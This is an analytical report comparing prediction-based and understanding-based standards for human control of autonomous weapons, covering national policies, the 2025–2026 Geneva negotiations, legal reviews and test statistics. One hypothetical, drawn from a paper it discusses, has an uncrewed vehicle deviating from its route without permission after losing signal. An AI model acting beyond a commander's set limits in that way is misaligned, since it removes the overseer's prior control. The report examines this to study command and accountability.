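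*Meaningful Human Command* adapts the comparison with subordinates. Many Western armies practise mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of a mission, its limits and the acceptable risk, then leaves the method to subordinates. The paper applies this to machines by having designers and commanders restrict the choices open to a machine instead of trying to predict its actions, which may be impossible. This approach still depends on prediction, because the machine must operate predictably in its situation.

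The paper's main example is a fictional uncrewed vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers the commander three routes. The commander chooses the partly covered one and tells the vehicle to report any deviation that would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this but has no signal, so it takes the detour without permission. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

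The decision seems sensible for an ambulance, but the example is less reassuring for a weapon. If a munition lost contact and searched beyond its assigned square, the commander could not undo a strike they later disapproved of. Miller's approach is safer here, because the commander decides before launch what the weapon does when it loses contact.

### Using a system that nobody can explain

Wood and Rebera argue that a commander acting responsibly should usually not use an opaque system. They make an exception for commanders who would otherwise run out of judgement, which they treat as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. In their example, a commander can cope with the enemy forces gathering but could not also handle a second front or sabotage in the rear. If no simpler system or colleague can take over some of the work, the commander might let an opaque system launch interceptors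 at incoming missiles.

Even then, the commander needs some idea of how the system works, what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be. Commanders who know none of this should not use the system. Those who know only a little should compensate by setting tighter limits on when and where it operates. Superiors should take the decision away from officers who lack the judgement to make it.

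An opaque system may do something surprising at any moment, and an exhausted commander would be badly placed to deal with it. So one part of Wood and Rebera's advice seems unwise. They think that commanders who have delegated tasks to such a system should have almost no judgement left by the end of the mission or day, because otherwise they delegated too much.

Wood and Rebera also return to Wood's earlier comparison of a skilled operator to an animal handler. In some ways an autonomous weapon is more like a dog than a soldier. A dog has no legal duties and cannot explain itself, yet its handler learns to read small signs of what it is about to do. But a handler works beside the same dog for years, whereas developers may retrain a munition's software every few weeks, and a munition out of contact gives its operator no signs to read.

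Wood holds that commanders need dependable behaviour more than explanations. If understanding means insight into how the software reaches its answers, this view puts prediction above understanding. But under most of these theories, the commander needs only practical knowledge of what the weapon can do and when it goes wrong. Wood and many supporters of the prediction standard could accept that.

### A commander can be confident and wrong

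One objection to the understanding standard is that confidence in a weapon does not make it safe. Hua notes that people may trust a learning system more because it is sophisticated and they cannot follow its reasoning, and may then fail to intervene even when it obviously malfunctions.

Miller can reply that only reasonable confidence counts. Commanders must seek out reasonably available information, and they cannot rely on assurances they should have known were unreliable. This resembles the test the ICTY applied to the siege of Sarajevo. The prediction standard has the same problem, since a commander's confident prediction can also be wrong.

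The reply defends the commander but does less to protect civilians. A reasonable commander will not know about a flaw that is missing from every test report, and will launch the weapon. Strict limits on area and time would reduce the harm even from an undiscovered flaw. The understanding standard can provide similar protection only if it treats such limits as a precaution against unknown flaws, as Wood and Rebera do, as well as a response to known ones.

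### Can anyone check what a commander understands?

Investigators would also find it hard to verify that a commander understood a weapon. They can compare a written prediction with what happened, but understanding is a state of mind that a commander can easily claim to have had. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that no single person understands or controls these systems well enough to bear legal blame for what they do. It calls for technical standards for explainability and binding bans on unpredictable weapons.

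Supporters can answer by requiring evidence of understanding. Corn wants each state to set compliance standards that a weapon must meet before the army fields it, and to have lawyers with a thorough knowledge of the technology review the weapon. An army could also make commanders write down the five checklist items before a launch, along with what would lead them to call off the attack. Investigators could later compare this record with the test reports and what the weapon did.

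Wood and Rebera's version is harder to verify, because they believe good judgement cannot be reduced to rules. A superior who knows an officer well may be able to assess that officer's judgement, but a court or a foreign government could not. The prediction standard has a similar weakness, since the ICRC does not say how low the chance of a mistaken strike must be.

### Is this prediction by another name?

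The objection that most narrows the disagreement is that confidence in lawful conduct is itself a prediction. Hua makes this point in praising Schuller for moving from "control as human intervention" to "control as predictability". A commander who is confident that an attack will be proportionate must have estimated how many civilians it will harm, which is a prediction about its effects.

Supporters can reply that it is easier to predict whether a strike will be lawful than to predict exactly what the weapon will do. That is true in an empty desert, but only because there are no civilians to harm. In a town, whether a strike is lawful depends on what the munition hits, when, and who is nearby, so predicting lawfulness takes more information than predicting the weapon's action alone. The understanding standard therefore makes the commander's task easiest where civilians are least at risk.

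In a town, the standards differ in practice mainly over whether being able to intervene can make up for being unable to predict what the weapon will do. Under Miller's model, a commander who cannot rely on the weapon to tell tanks from civilian vehicles may still use it if someone supervises its attacks. The ICRC also values supervision but would keep the weapon away from civilians altogether.

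## Which standard have states written down?

Of the major military powers, Britain has come closest to adopting the understanding standard as national policy. The United States combines human judgement with tested behaviour. China would ban only weapons that meet several conditions, including that nobody can stop them. In Geneva, where these governments had to agree on a single text, they argued about the word "predictable" until the last days of the talks and then left it out of the text.

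### Britain: "appropriately understood"

In June 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence published five ethical principles for military AI in a policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The third requires that AI systems and their outputs be "appropriately understood" by the relevant people, and that designers build in ways to understand them.

The appropriate level of understanding depends on a person's role. According to the paper, a user may need to know what a system is for, where it works properly, when not to use it, how well it performs and how it can fail. A commander in the radar hunt would need to know much the same things.

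The ministry accepts that some learning systems are difficult to explain fully, so it requires that people be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy whoever is formally responsible. An opaque radar-recognition program could pass if testers had checked its outputs carefully. But Shaya's networks performed excellently in familiar conditions and poorly in others, so an audit of outputs helps a commander little unless it covers conditions like those of the mission.

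British policy also involves prediction. The fifth principle requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable. The paper also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which can mean live supervision or limits set beforehand. A commander who relies on limits alone has to foresee what the weapon might do within them, because nobody will be supervising it as it operates.

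In November 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, a directive that turns the principles into instructions for the teams that develop, buy and use AI. It makes senior officers responsible for seeing that their organisations follow the instructions. The principle contains no threshold, so the chain of command has to decide what "appropriately" means for each weapon.

### The United States: human judgement and tested behaviour

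The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". A person does not have to approve each attack. American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the type of fighting and the circumstances.

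The directive treats prediction mainly as an engineering task. Developers and testers must show that a weapon will function "as anticipated" in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further instructions. Designers must also reduce the probability of unintended strikes and the harm from such strikes.

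In the radar hunt, a munition that kept searching after two hours or outside the square would violate these requirements. Diving on the airfield's weather radar would be the kind of error that developers are supposed to make rare, but the directive does not specify how rare.

Under American policy, then, engineers and testers predict the weapon's behaviour before the armed forces field it, and the commander relies on their prediction when judging an attack. This division of work fits Wood's argument that designers need explanations more than commanders do. But the commander may receive a prediction that testers made for different conditions. The directive also requires training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand, but neither will reveal a flaw that the testers missed.

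In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls for training so that people who use or approve these systems "sufficiently understand" their capabilities and limitations. It also calls for states to be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond, for example by switching the system off. Together these commitments come very close to the understanding standard, although the declaration is not legally binding and covers military AI in general.

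### China and Russia

China set out a different approach in a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks. It described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as having five features:

- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any stage of the mission.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond human expectations.

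An acceptable weapon could still be highly autonomous, as long as people kept control of it and could suspend it at any time.

Only the last feature directly concerns prediction, and it applies to learning after activation. China also appears to require all five features together. If so, the ban would not cover a weapon with an off switch, even if its users could not predict what it would do. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, since it would endanger their own soldiers. The Chinese proposal therefore mainly concerns whether people can intervene, and leaves open how well a commander must be able to predict the behaviour of software that has stopped learning.

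Russia opposes any new restrictions. According to the United Nations transcript of a September 2026 meeting, its delegate called human control important for complying with IHL but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Under this approach, a state could adopt either standard or neither.

### How four words left the Geneva text

The Group of Governmental Experts works by consensus, so any party to the convention can block a sentence. The Group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it to find wording that everyone could accept. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, and more changes in September 2025.

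An earlier version called for the effects of autonomous weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. None of these four words appears in the version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). (Diplomats use "LAWS" for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) That version instead contained three provisions on foresight and understanding:

- **A ban.** Nobody may use an autonomous weapon in a situation where its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL".
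- **A recommendation on effects.** States should ensure that those responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- **A recommendation on understanding.** States should ensure, through testing, training and instructions, that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

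The ban sets a prediction standard for a weapon's effects, and an attacker must be able both to foresee those effects and to limit them. An autonomous weapon as inaccurate as the Orkan rockets fired at Zagreb would fail only the second requirement, because its users could foresee the scatter but not limit it.

However, the ban uses the words "as required by IHL", and IHL does not specify how much foresight is enough. A government that thinks existing law permits a weapon that picks the wrong object once in fifty attacks could conclude that the ban permits it too. The ban therefore confirms that commanders must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, but leaves open how well they must foresee them.

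The rolling text's recommendation on effects resembled the ICRC's approach, because it used limits on the mission to make the outcome foreseeable. The text also recommended confining the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. However, it used "should" for these limits, while the ICRC wants binding ones.

The recommendation on understanding did not specify who had to understand the weapon. Other parts of the text called for training personnel to understand the capabilities and limitations of the weapon's autonomous functions in the expected circumstances, and for interfaces that people could understand. Together, these provisions would have covered most of what Miller wants a commander to know. The whole text was provisional because the Group had agreed that no part of it had consensus until all of it did.

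On 28 January 2026, the chair presented the changes in an online consultation with observers, including civil-society groups (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, objected that month to the deletion of the four words.

Losing "explainable" and "traceable" mattered more than losing "predictable". A commander who can anticipate a weapon's effects can predict them, but people can anticipate those effects from the weapon's test record without being able to explain its choices or reconstruct its failures.

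### The words come back

The chair circulated another rolling text in June 2026 and a draft of the final report on 7 July, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In its August comments, the ICRC called adequate predictability and reliability essential. The disputed terms were back in paragraph 40(c) of the draft by the Group's last session, which opened on 31 August.

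Delegates debated the paragraph on 2 September. The United Nations' transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), was produced by speech-recognition software, so it is more reliable for the delegates' positions than for their exact words.

Several states wanted to keep the terms. Mexico thought they provided a basis for meaningful human control and accountability, and Spain considered them cornerstones of compliance with IHL. Peru wanted to keep all four. Panama supported the chair's draft of the paragraph and noted that a very large number of states did too.

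Ukraine, which was at war, considered the paragraph common sense because any responsible user of an autonomous weapon, and anyone responsible in the chain of command, has an interest in the weapon being predictable and reliable. They do have that interest, but an army can want a predictable weapon without accepting a duty to use only predictable ones. An army under attack might prefer a less predictable weapon to none.

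Other states accepted the terms but wanted to qualify them. According to other delegations, France proposed inserting "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia, Singapore and Japan supported this, and Britain proposed "sufficiently predictable". Singapore noted that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required.

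### What "adequately" would have meant

Australia proposed the most useful standard. A weapon would have to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with IHL. The proposal defines "enough" by these two purposes and sets no fixed error rate.

Suppose the radar-hunting software sometimes mistakes a weather radar for an air-defence radar. If reconnaissance finds no weather radar in the square, the commander may know enough to judge the attack lawful. If there is one at the airfield, the same weapon may not be predictable enough for the commander to make that judgment until the square is redrawn to exclude the airfield.

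With a qualifier like this, each government would judge whether its own weapons were adequate, probably on the basis of secret tests, and other governments would find it difficult to disagree. But leaving the qualifier out would not have solved this problem, because no weapon is predictable in every respect. Governments would still have had to read some qualifier into the word, and they might not have chosen the same one.

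Britain also pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, although engineers and policymakers use them widely. "Traceable" was especially likely to mislead, because a lawyer might take it to mean that investigators can trace a strike back to an accountable person. Britain explained that in AI policy it generally means being able to reconstruct a system's development, the data behind it and the logic of its decisions. Since this is close to explainability, Britain suggested using only "explainable".

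Britain also wanted to specify that the explanation should go to the people who make decisions about a system's development and use. That group includes engineers and procurement officials as well as commanders. An army could satisfy such a rule by having its engineers study the network closely and give the commander only a list of places to avoid. The rule would be easier to satisfy than the ICRC's proposed treaty language, which would require the user to be able to explain the weapon.

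### Whether the draft already covered the four ideas

Some delegations argued that the disputed terms had nothing to do with existing obligations. Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, disagreed. It argued that although no IHL treaty lists predictability as a separate requirement, the rules imply it, because commanders cannot take precautions or weigh expected harm to civilians unless they can foresee an attack's effects.

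The two institutes nevertheless shared the concern that the terms were unclear. They preferred to spread their substance across the text instead of putting four labels in one paragraph, and argued that the draft already did most of this.

| Term | Where the two institutes found its substance in the draft |
|---|---|
| Predictability | The ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate |
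| Reliability | Provisions on stable performance, testing and bias in data |
| Explainability | Provisions on understanding the weapon's expected use, anticipated effects, capabilities and limitations |
| Traceability | Very little; they proposed that states keep records, such as operating logs, of how weapons functioned |

They concluded that if the Group could not agree on paragraph 40(c), it could delete the paragraph without losing its substance, as long as it added the sentence on records.

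They make a strong case for predictability, because the ban on unforeseeable effects is more forceful than a recommendation that weapons be predictable. Their case for explainability is weaker. An officer may understand that a munition works well over open fields and badly near towns without anyone being able to explain why. Wood and the ICRC disagree over this difference between practical knowledge and explanation, and moving explainability into the provisions on understanding would implicitly settle the disagreement in Wood's favour.

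### From "understood" to "can be understood"

The chair circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September. He said he had kept the disputed terms because many delegations considered them very important, according to that day's United Nations transcript. Other delegations did not regard them as agreed terms of IHL or share an interpretation of them, so he had added text clarifying what they meant in this context.

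He also made a small change to the requirement on understanding. The new draft required only that a weapon can be understood because, he said, it is difficult to ensure that someone actually understands it.

This change partly solves the problem of verifying understanding, because inspectors can check whether a weapon has a clear manual and thorough test reports more easily than they can check what an officer knew at a particular time. But a commander may still not understand a weapon that can be understood. The new wording also leaves open who must be able to understand the weapon. If it is enough that the developer's engineers can, the requirement does little to help the officer who has to judge the attack.

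Most of the first reactions were favourable. Canada and South Korea were ready to accept the draft, and France could live with it. Switzerland called it a minimum and warned that further deletions would put the whole package at risk. The United States wanted the text to state existing law accurately and make clear which provisions were not law. That concern applied to the four terms, which even some of their supporters had agreed were not established legal terms.

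### What survived

The Group adopted its final report by consensus, officially on 4 September, though the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version again contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. States also removed references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and narrowed the scope from all international law to IHL. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

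The report kept the requirement that people can understand the weapon. This requirement covers the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. When the chair presented the report the following week, he described the requirement as the basis for the measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. The report also requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law.

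The ban on using weapons with unforeseeable effects appears to have stayed in the text too. On 2 September it was in paragraph 32. Two days later, according to the United Nations transcript of the final afternoon, Türkiye listed paragraph 32 among those that used the word "must". The list, which Türkiye did not present as complete, did not include the paragraph on understanding that followed the one on legal reviews. If the Group kept this distinction in the December text, states have accepted foreseeing effects as a legal duty and understanding only as good practice.

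The two institutes had therefore predicted the result fairly well. The adopted elements keep much of the substance of predictability but don't use the word. They also keep a version of understanding that does not depend on explanation. They preserve traceability least. The day before the adoption, the chair had cut the paragraph on investigating incidents to what he considered essential. The institutes had wanted to add their sentence on records to that paragraph.

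Austria welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch called the report significantly watered down but still thought it was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

### How states can read the adopted text

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations. In its view, the paragraphs with "must" only reflect duties each state already has and do not show that those duties are customary law for everyone. Türkiye, like the United States, is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It also denied that control and human judgement are new legal standards or that they require constant direct control of a weapon.

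On this reading, paragraph 32 adds nothing to existing law and does not settle how much foresight that law requires. States that want a stricter rule can reply that every government at the talks accepted a ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, whatever each thinks about the ban's source. They can cite that acceptance in the next round of talks, though Türkiye's statement will also be on the record.

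Türkiye also stated that nothing in the report should require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. This condition affects what commanders can know, because many armies buy weapons from abroad, and an army that knew nothing about a munition's training data would have to find the munition's weaknesses through its own tests. A manufacturer could summarize the terrain, weather and viewing angles in the data without revealing its trade secrets, and buyers could insist on such a summary.

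The new definition describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas the December text required them to be "functionally integrated". The chair considered the meaning unchanged, but Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a military network, one sensor may find a possible target, another confirm it and a third device attack it, and these roles may change with the circumstances. Sari argues that, under the new definition, it may not be possible to tell in advance which components make up the weapon.

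If Sari is right, both standards become harder to meet. Suppose the radar-hunting munitions can also receive reports from any passing friendly drone. The commander may have thorough test results for the munitions but none for the munitions combined with that drone's software. To anticipate the effects, the commander would have to know which devices might send reports, or stop the munitions from accepting reports from outside the mission.

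### The November decision

The parties to the convention met in Geneva in November for their Seventh Review Conference. The Group had recommended that they endorse its elements, without prejudice to future discussions, and decide by consensus how to continue. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that, at the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

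Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They wanted to negotiate it within a year, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law covers these weapons.

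On 21 November, the conference settled on a weaker mandate. The Group is "to elaborate by consensus" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after drafting it whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

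The choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework matters more for understanding than for prediction. The duty to foresee and limit the effects of an attack already has a basis in Additional Protocol I and in customary law, so a protocol that repeated it would mainly make it explicit and bind any states that joined despite doubting it. No existing treaty expressly requires that people be able to understand a weapon before a commander uses it. That requirement would be a new obligation if states wrote it into a binding protocol with "must", but in a voluntary framework it would only be advice.

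The drafters can also reopen the wording, since the September elements do not limit the outcome of later talks. States that wanted "predictable" and "explainable" can propose those words again, but they will need agreement from the governments that would not accept them in September.

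## What can testing and legal review tell a commander?

Whatever wording states agree on, a commander will know an autonomous weapon mostly through other people's tests. An officer about to launch radar-hunting munitions can't test them over the target area beforehand. Testers have to find out how the weapon behaves, lawyers have to decide whether and where the armed forces may use it, and someone has to pass the results on in a form the officer can use.

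### How a weapons review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The reviewer can therefore reject the weapon, approve it, or approve it only for certain uses.

A legal review checks a weapon against the bans on particular kinds of weapon, such as chemical weapons and lasers designed to blind. A radar-hunting munition with an ordinary explosive warhead passes this part easily. It is harder to judge whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature. According to the ICRC, the answer for an autonomous weapon depends on whether the target profile fits only military objectives, how accurately the sensor detects the relevant signals, how reliably the software matches them to the profile, and how accurately the munition hits the selected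 target.

A high score on one measure does not make up for a failure on another. Suppose the software matches signals to its target profile perfectly, but the airfield's weather radar emits a signal that fits the profile. An engineer who measured only the matching would find no error, yet the munition would attack a civilian object.

The reviewer has to foresee how the weapon will behave in its normal or expected use, not in every possible misuse. The ICRC concludes that the weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable, because otherwise the reviewer could not anticipate how it will operate. It cites a 2021 paper in which the chair of the Geneva group called for a full understanding of the weapon's capabilities and limitations but only "sufficient confidence about its effects".

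British policy demands less explanation than the ICRC does. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision by a learning system. "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems," according to the directive. It relies on testing to establish the overall risk. A British reviewer could therefore approve an opaque munition that a reviewer following the ICRC would have to reject.

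The British position is more workable because nearly all systems that learn from large datasets are opaque. But a reviewer who does not know why a network recognises radars can vouch for it only in conditions like those in the trials.

Even after a favourable review, the commander still has to judge the particular attack. The reviewer considers the weapon's expected use in general, perhaps years earlier, while the commander has to consider its use in a specific square on a specific afternoon. A reviewer can forbid launches within five kilometres of a weather radar, but somebody still has to find out whether there is one within that distance.

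In the United Nations transcript of 2 September 2026, Ukraine's delegate observed that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none. A commander whose army bought its munitions abroad may not know how thoroughly the seller's government reviewed them. The December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS encouraged states to exchange review practices voluntarily, subject to security and commercial secrecy. Britain considered this the most valuable part of the provision on reviews because it could build international confidence in the standards states apply.

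### What a clean set of trials proves

A worked example shows how much a commander can learn from test results. Its figures are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

Suppose testers send the munition past 300 objects that are not air-defence radars, such as trucks, buses and weather radars, and it attacks none of them. A munition with a small error rate could still get this result by luck. If the chance of a wrong attack is *p* in each encounter and the encounters are independent, the chance of no wrong attacks in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

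Statisticians estimate the highest plausible error rate after a test with no errors by finding the rate *p* at which such a result would have only a 5% chance. For 300 trials, they solve (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 and get just under 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper bound at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without an error, which is 1% for 300 trials and 0.1% for 3,000.

If a weapon makes no errors in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, an error-free result would occur less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

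A one per cent chance of error per object adds up over a mission. If the munitions encounter 20 such objects, the chance of at least one wrong strike could be as high as 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. After 3,000 clean trials, that upper limit would be about 2%. The army would need about 6,000 clean trials to get it below 1%.

The commander can also reduce the risk by limiting the mission. If a smaller square or a shorter search cuts the number of encounters from twenty to ten, the upper bound on the risk after 300 trials falls from 18% to just under 10%.

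### Why the mix of objects matters more than the number of trials

All these figures assume that the trials resembled the mission. Suppose instead that a tenth of the objects in the square are of a kind the testers never tried, such as mobile phone masts on trailers. If the munition attacks these 20% of the time and the other objects 1% of the time, its average error rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2.9%. The chance of at least one wrong strike in 20 encounters is then 1 − 0.971²⁰, or about 44%.

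| Trials without an error | Objects in the square | Chance of at least one wrong strike in 20 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Same mix as in the trials | Up to 18% |
| 3,000 | Same mix as in the trials | Up to 2% |
| 300 | One in ten is an untested phone mast | Up to about 44% |
| 3,000 | One in ten is an untested phone mast | Up to about 34% |

Ten times as many trials with the same objects would barely help, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the masts. But 14 trials with masts would have had about a 96% chance of producing at least one wrong attack (1 − 0.8¹⁴). If the testers had chosen their 300 objects at random from places like the square, about 30 would have been masts, and there is only about a one in 800 chance that the munition would have attacked none of them.

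The 1% bound therefore does not apply in the square with the masts, because the formula is valid only if the trials are a random sample of the objects that the weapon will encounter. It also does not apply if the weather, the ground or the viewing angle differs in a way that affects the software, as in Shaya's experiments.

Repeated trials with the same objects can also make the bound misleading. Suppose the 300 encounters were 30 passes over each of ten trucks, and the software always produces the same result for the same truck. The testers have then in effect carried out only ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26%. A commander who hears only that the munition passed 300 trials cannot tell whether they were repeated in this way.

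### What each standard could do with these results

A test without errors does little to help a commander meet the prediction standard. The ICRC would require the commander to know what, if anything, besides enemy radars could set off the munition. After 300 trials without an error, testers can put an upper limit on the munition's error rate, but they have not found any object that it mistakes for a radar. If it had attacked three excavators during testing, its measured error rate would be higher, but the commander would know to look for excavators. Armies that take the prediction standard seriously should therefore have testers search for objects that cause errors.

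The understanding standard depends more on knowing what the trials included. An officer who knows that nobody tested the munition near phone masts can look for masts on a map and redraw the square. But testers cannot list every kind of object they left out, and they are most likely to overlook the ones nobody thought could be a problem.

Neither standard specifies an acceptable chance of attacking the wrong thing. A possible 18% chance seems far too high if the square contains occupied vehicles. A 2% chance might be acceptable when the target is an important radar, though not under the ICRC's approach if the commander could reduce it further. The choice of standard makes little difference for the phone masts, because the commander cannot predict or understand a problem that nobody has found.

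### What British testers are supposed to do

The British directive addresses several of these weaknesses. It requires teams to define a system's "operational design domain", meaning the conditions they designed it for. They must then demonstrate acceptable behaviour throughout that domain, including at its boundaries and in realistic unusual cases. For the munition, the domain might be dry, open country in daylight, with certain angles of approach.

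A separate team must check the system with data that the developers did not use and, where possible, should collect these data separately. If developers divide one collection of pictures into two parts, the same telltale backgrounds will probably appear in both, and a network that has learned to recognise those backgrounds could pass the check. The directive still allows teams to divide a single collection, and requires them to verify that each part has the same characteristics as the whole. This keeps the parts comparable, but it would also preserve a misleading background.

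The directive also requires teams to show that a system behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside its domain. For a munition, that would usually mean not attacking. But the directive acknowledges that probably nobody can identify all such inputs. Testers can show that the munition ignores the strange objects they thought of, but, as with the phone masts, they can't show how it will respond to those they didn't.

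The directive also suggests that when AI replaces an existing system or a human decision, it may be enough to show that overall performance is at least as good as before. It adds that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs as long as the overall outcome is acceptable. This provision suits office software better than weapons, because a weapon's wrong output can be a strike on a civilian bus.

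Teams may depart from requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the additional risk. The directive partly offsets this flexibility by barring the armed forces from adopting AI when assurance itself is too uncertain.

### How far practice has come

Much less is public about whether armies test to this standard. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises statements from senior officers responsible for AI across 17 defence organisations, including the army, navy and air force. It describes the ministry's implementation of its responsible-AI policy as "at a formative stage".

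The biggest problem reported in all of the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. Turning general policy into instructions for particular systems "remains an ongoing task". The ministry also warned of duplicated work and lower quality where organisations lacked the maturity to "act as intelligent customers", that is, to judge what a supplier is offering.

These weaknesses affect the steps a commander relies on most. Someone with the right expertise has to notice that 300 trials used only ten trucks, or that a supplier's pictures all came from one kind of terrain. A team with too few experts may miss such problems and accept the overall score.

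The ministry deserves credit for publishing the problems, but its report covers everything from business software to operational systems and contains no test results. Readers therefore cannot tell whether weapons are tested more carefully than other systems. Armies have good reasons to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, since an enemy could exploit them.

### "Realistic" or "representative" tests

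The states meeting in Geneva also disagreed about what testing to require. According to the ICRC's comments of August 2026, the draft then called for testing in realistic and variable operational environments. By 2 September the chair had removed "variable", and Australia was asking to restore "realistic".

Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, and Ukraine wanted simulations that reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain objected to requiring simulations where other methods would do. Spain was content with a plain reference to testing and evaluation.

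Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security warned that without the word "variable", states could test a weapon in a narrow range of places unlike those where they would use it. They proposed the wording "representative and anticipated operational environments". Mexico said it could accept a reference to representativeness, which it attributed to the ICRC.

The worked example supports requiring trials to be "representative". A realistic trial, with live munitions, real vehicles, smoke and jamming, can still take place in a single desert. It might show whether the munition works in combat conditions, but not whether it would attack phone masts elsewhere. The 1% bound applies only if the objects and conditions in the trials match those of the mission.

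Simulations can include far more objects and places than live trials. But the British directive warns that AI may respond to features of the data that a person would not use, so developers should take care when training or testing it on artificial data. A simulated town might look convincing to a tester but lack the detail that would make the software fail in a real one.

### Getting the results to the commander

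The December text called for guidance, training and instructions for operators and for everyone in the responsible chain of command. In Geneva, Britain wanted to emphasise the operators. The commander who chooses the area and the time needs the information just as much, because an operator may not notice a phone mast on the screen until the munition is already diving at it.

The British directive requires every AI model to come with information about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. Teams must tell operators what conditions they designed the system for and set limits, which may be on area, time or function. Training should cover a wide range of situations, including unusual ones that force people to fall back on other ways of working. The aim is for users to learn how far to trust the system in different conditions.

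Some of this information will inevitably get lost on the way. A test report might run to hundreds of pages, while an officer may have a single card. "99% accurate" would fit on the card but would be nearly useless. A better card for the radar hunt might read:

> In 300 daytime encounters over dry, open ground, the munition attacked no civilian objects. Testers used 150 different vehicles and ten weather radars. Nobody has tested it in woodland, after dark or near phone masts, so a commander should not launch it in any of these conditions.

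An officer can act on this without knowing any statistics. The list of untested conditions is the most useful part, though a manufacturer has little reason to advertise it. Even if the munition spared all ten weather radars, ten is too few to justify much confidence about how it treats them. The bound for weather radars alone is about 26%, so a careful reviewer might add them to the list.

The directive also requires users to monitor the surroundings during operation to check that the system is still within its tested conditions. If it starts to rain over the square an hour after launch, a card about dry ground no longer applies. Written limits therefore work only if someone keeps checking the conditions against them, and a commander who ignores the limits may be held responsible for the result.

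### When a weapon changes after its review

If the munition keeps learning after activation, the 300 clean trials are no longer evidence about the version that attacks in the second hour.

New data can make software worse. The British directive warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a system loses an ability when it learns something new. In its first hour, a munition might learn to recognise a new type of enemy radar but become worse at telling radars from phone masts, and nobody would notice until it attacked a mast.

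The simplest remedy is to freeze the software before use. The munition can still record what it encounters, and developers can use the recordings to retrain the software at base. Testers and lawyers then examine the new version before a commander receives it. If the enemy introduces a new decoy, however, the approved update may not arrive for weeks.

The ICRC's position leads to much the same result. The ICRC holds that a state must carry out a new review if machine learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. A lawyer cannot do this in the minutes between when the munition learns something in flight and when it next attacks, so in practice it would have to stop attacking or stop learning.

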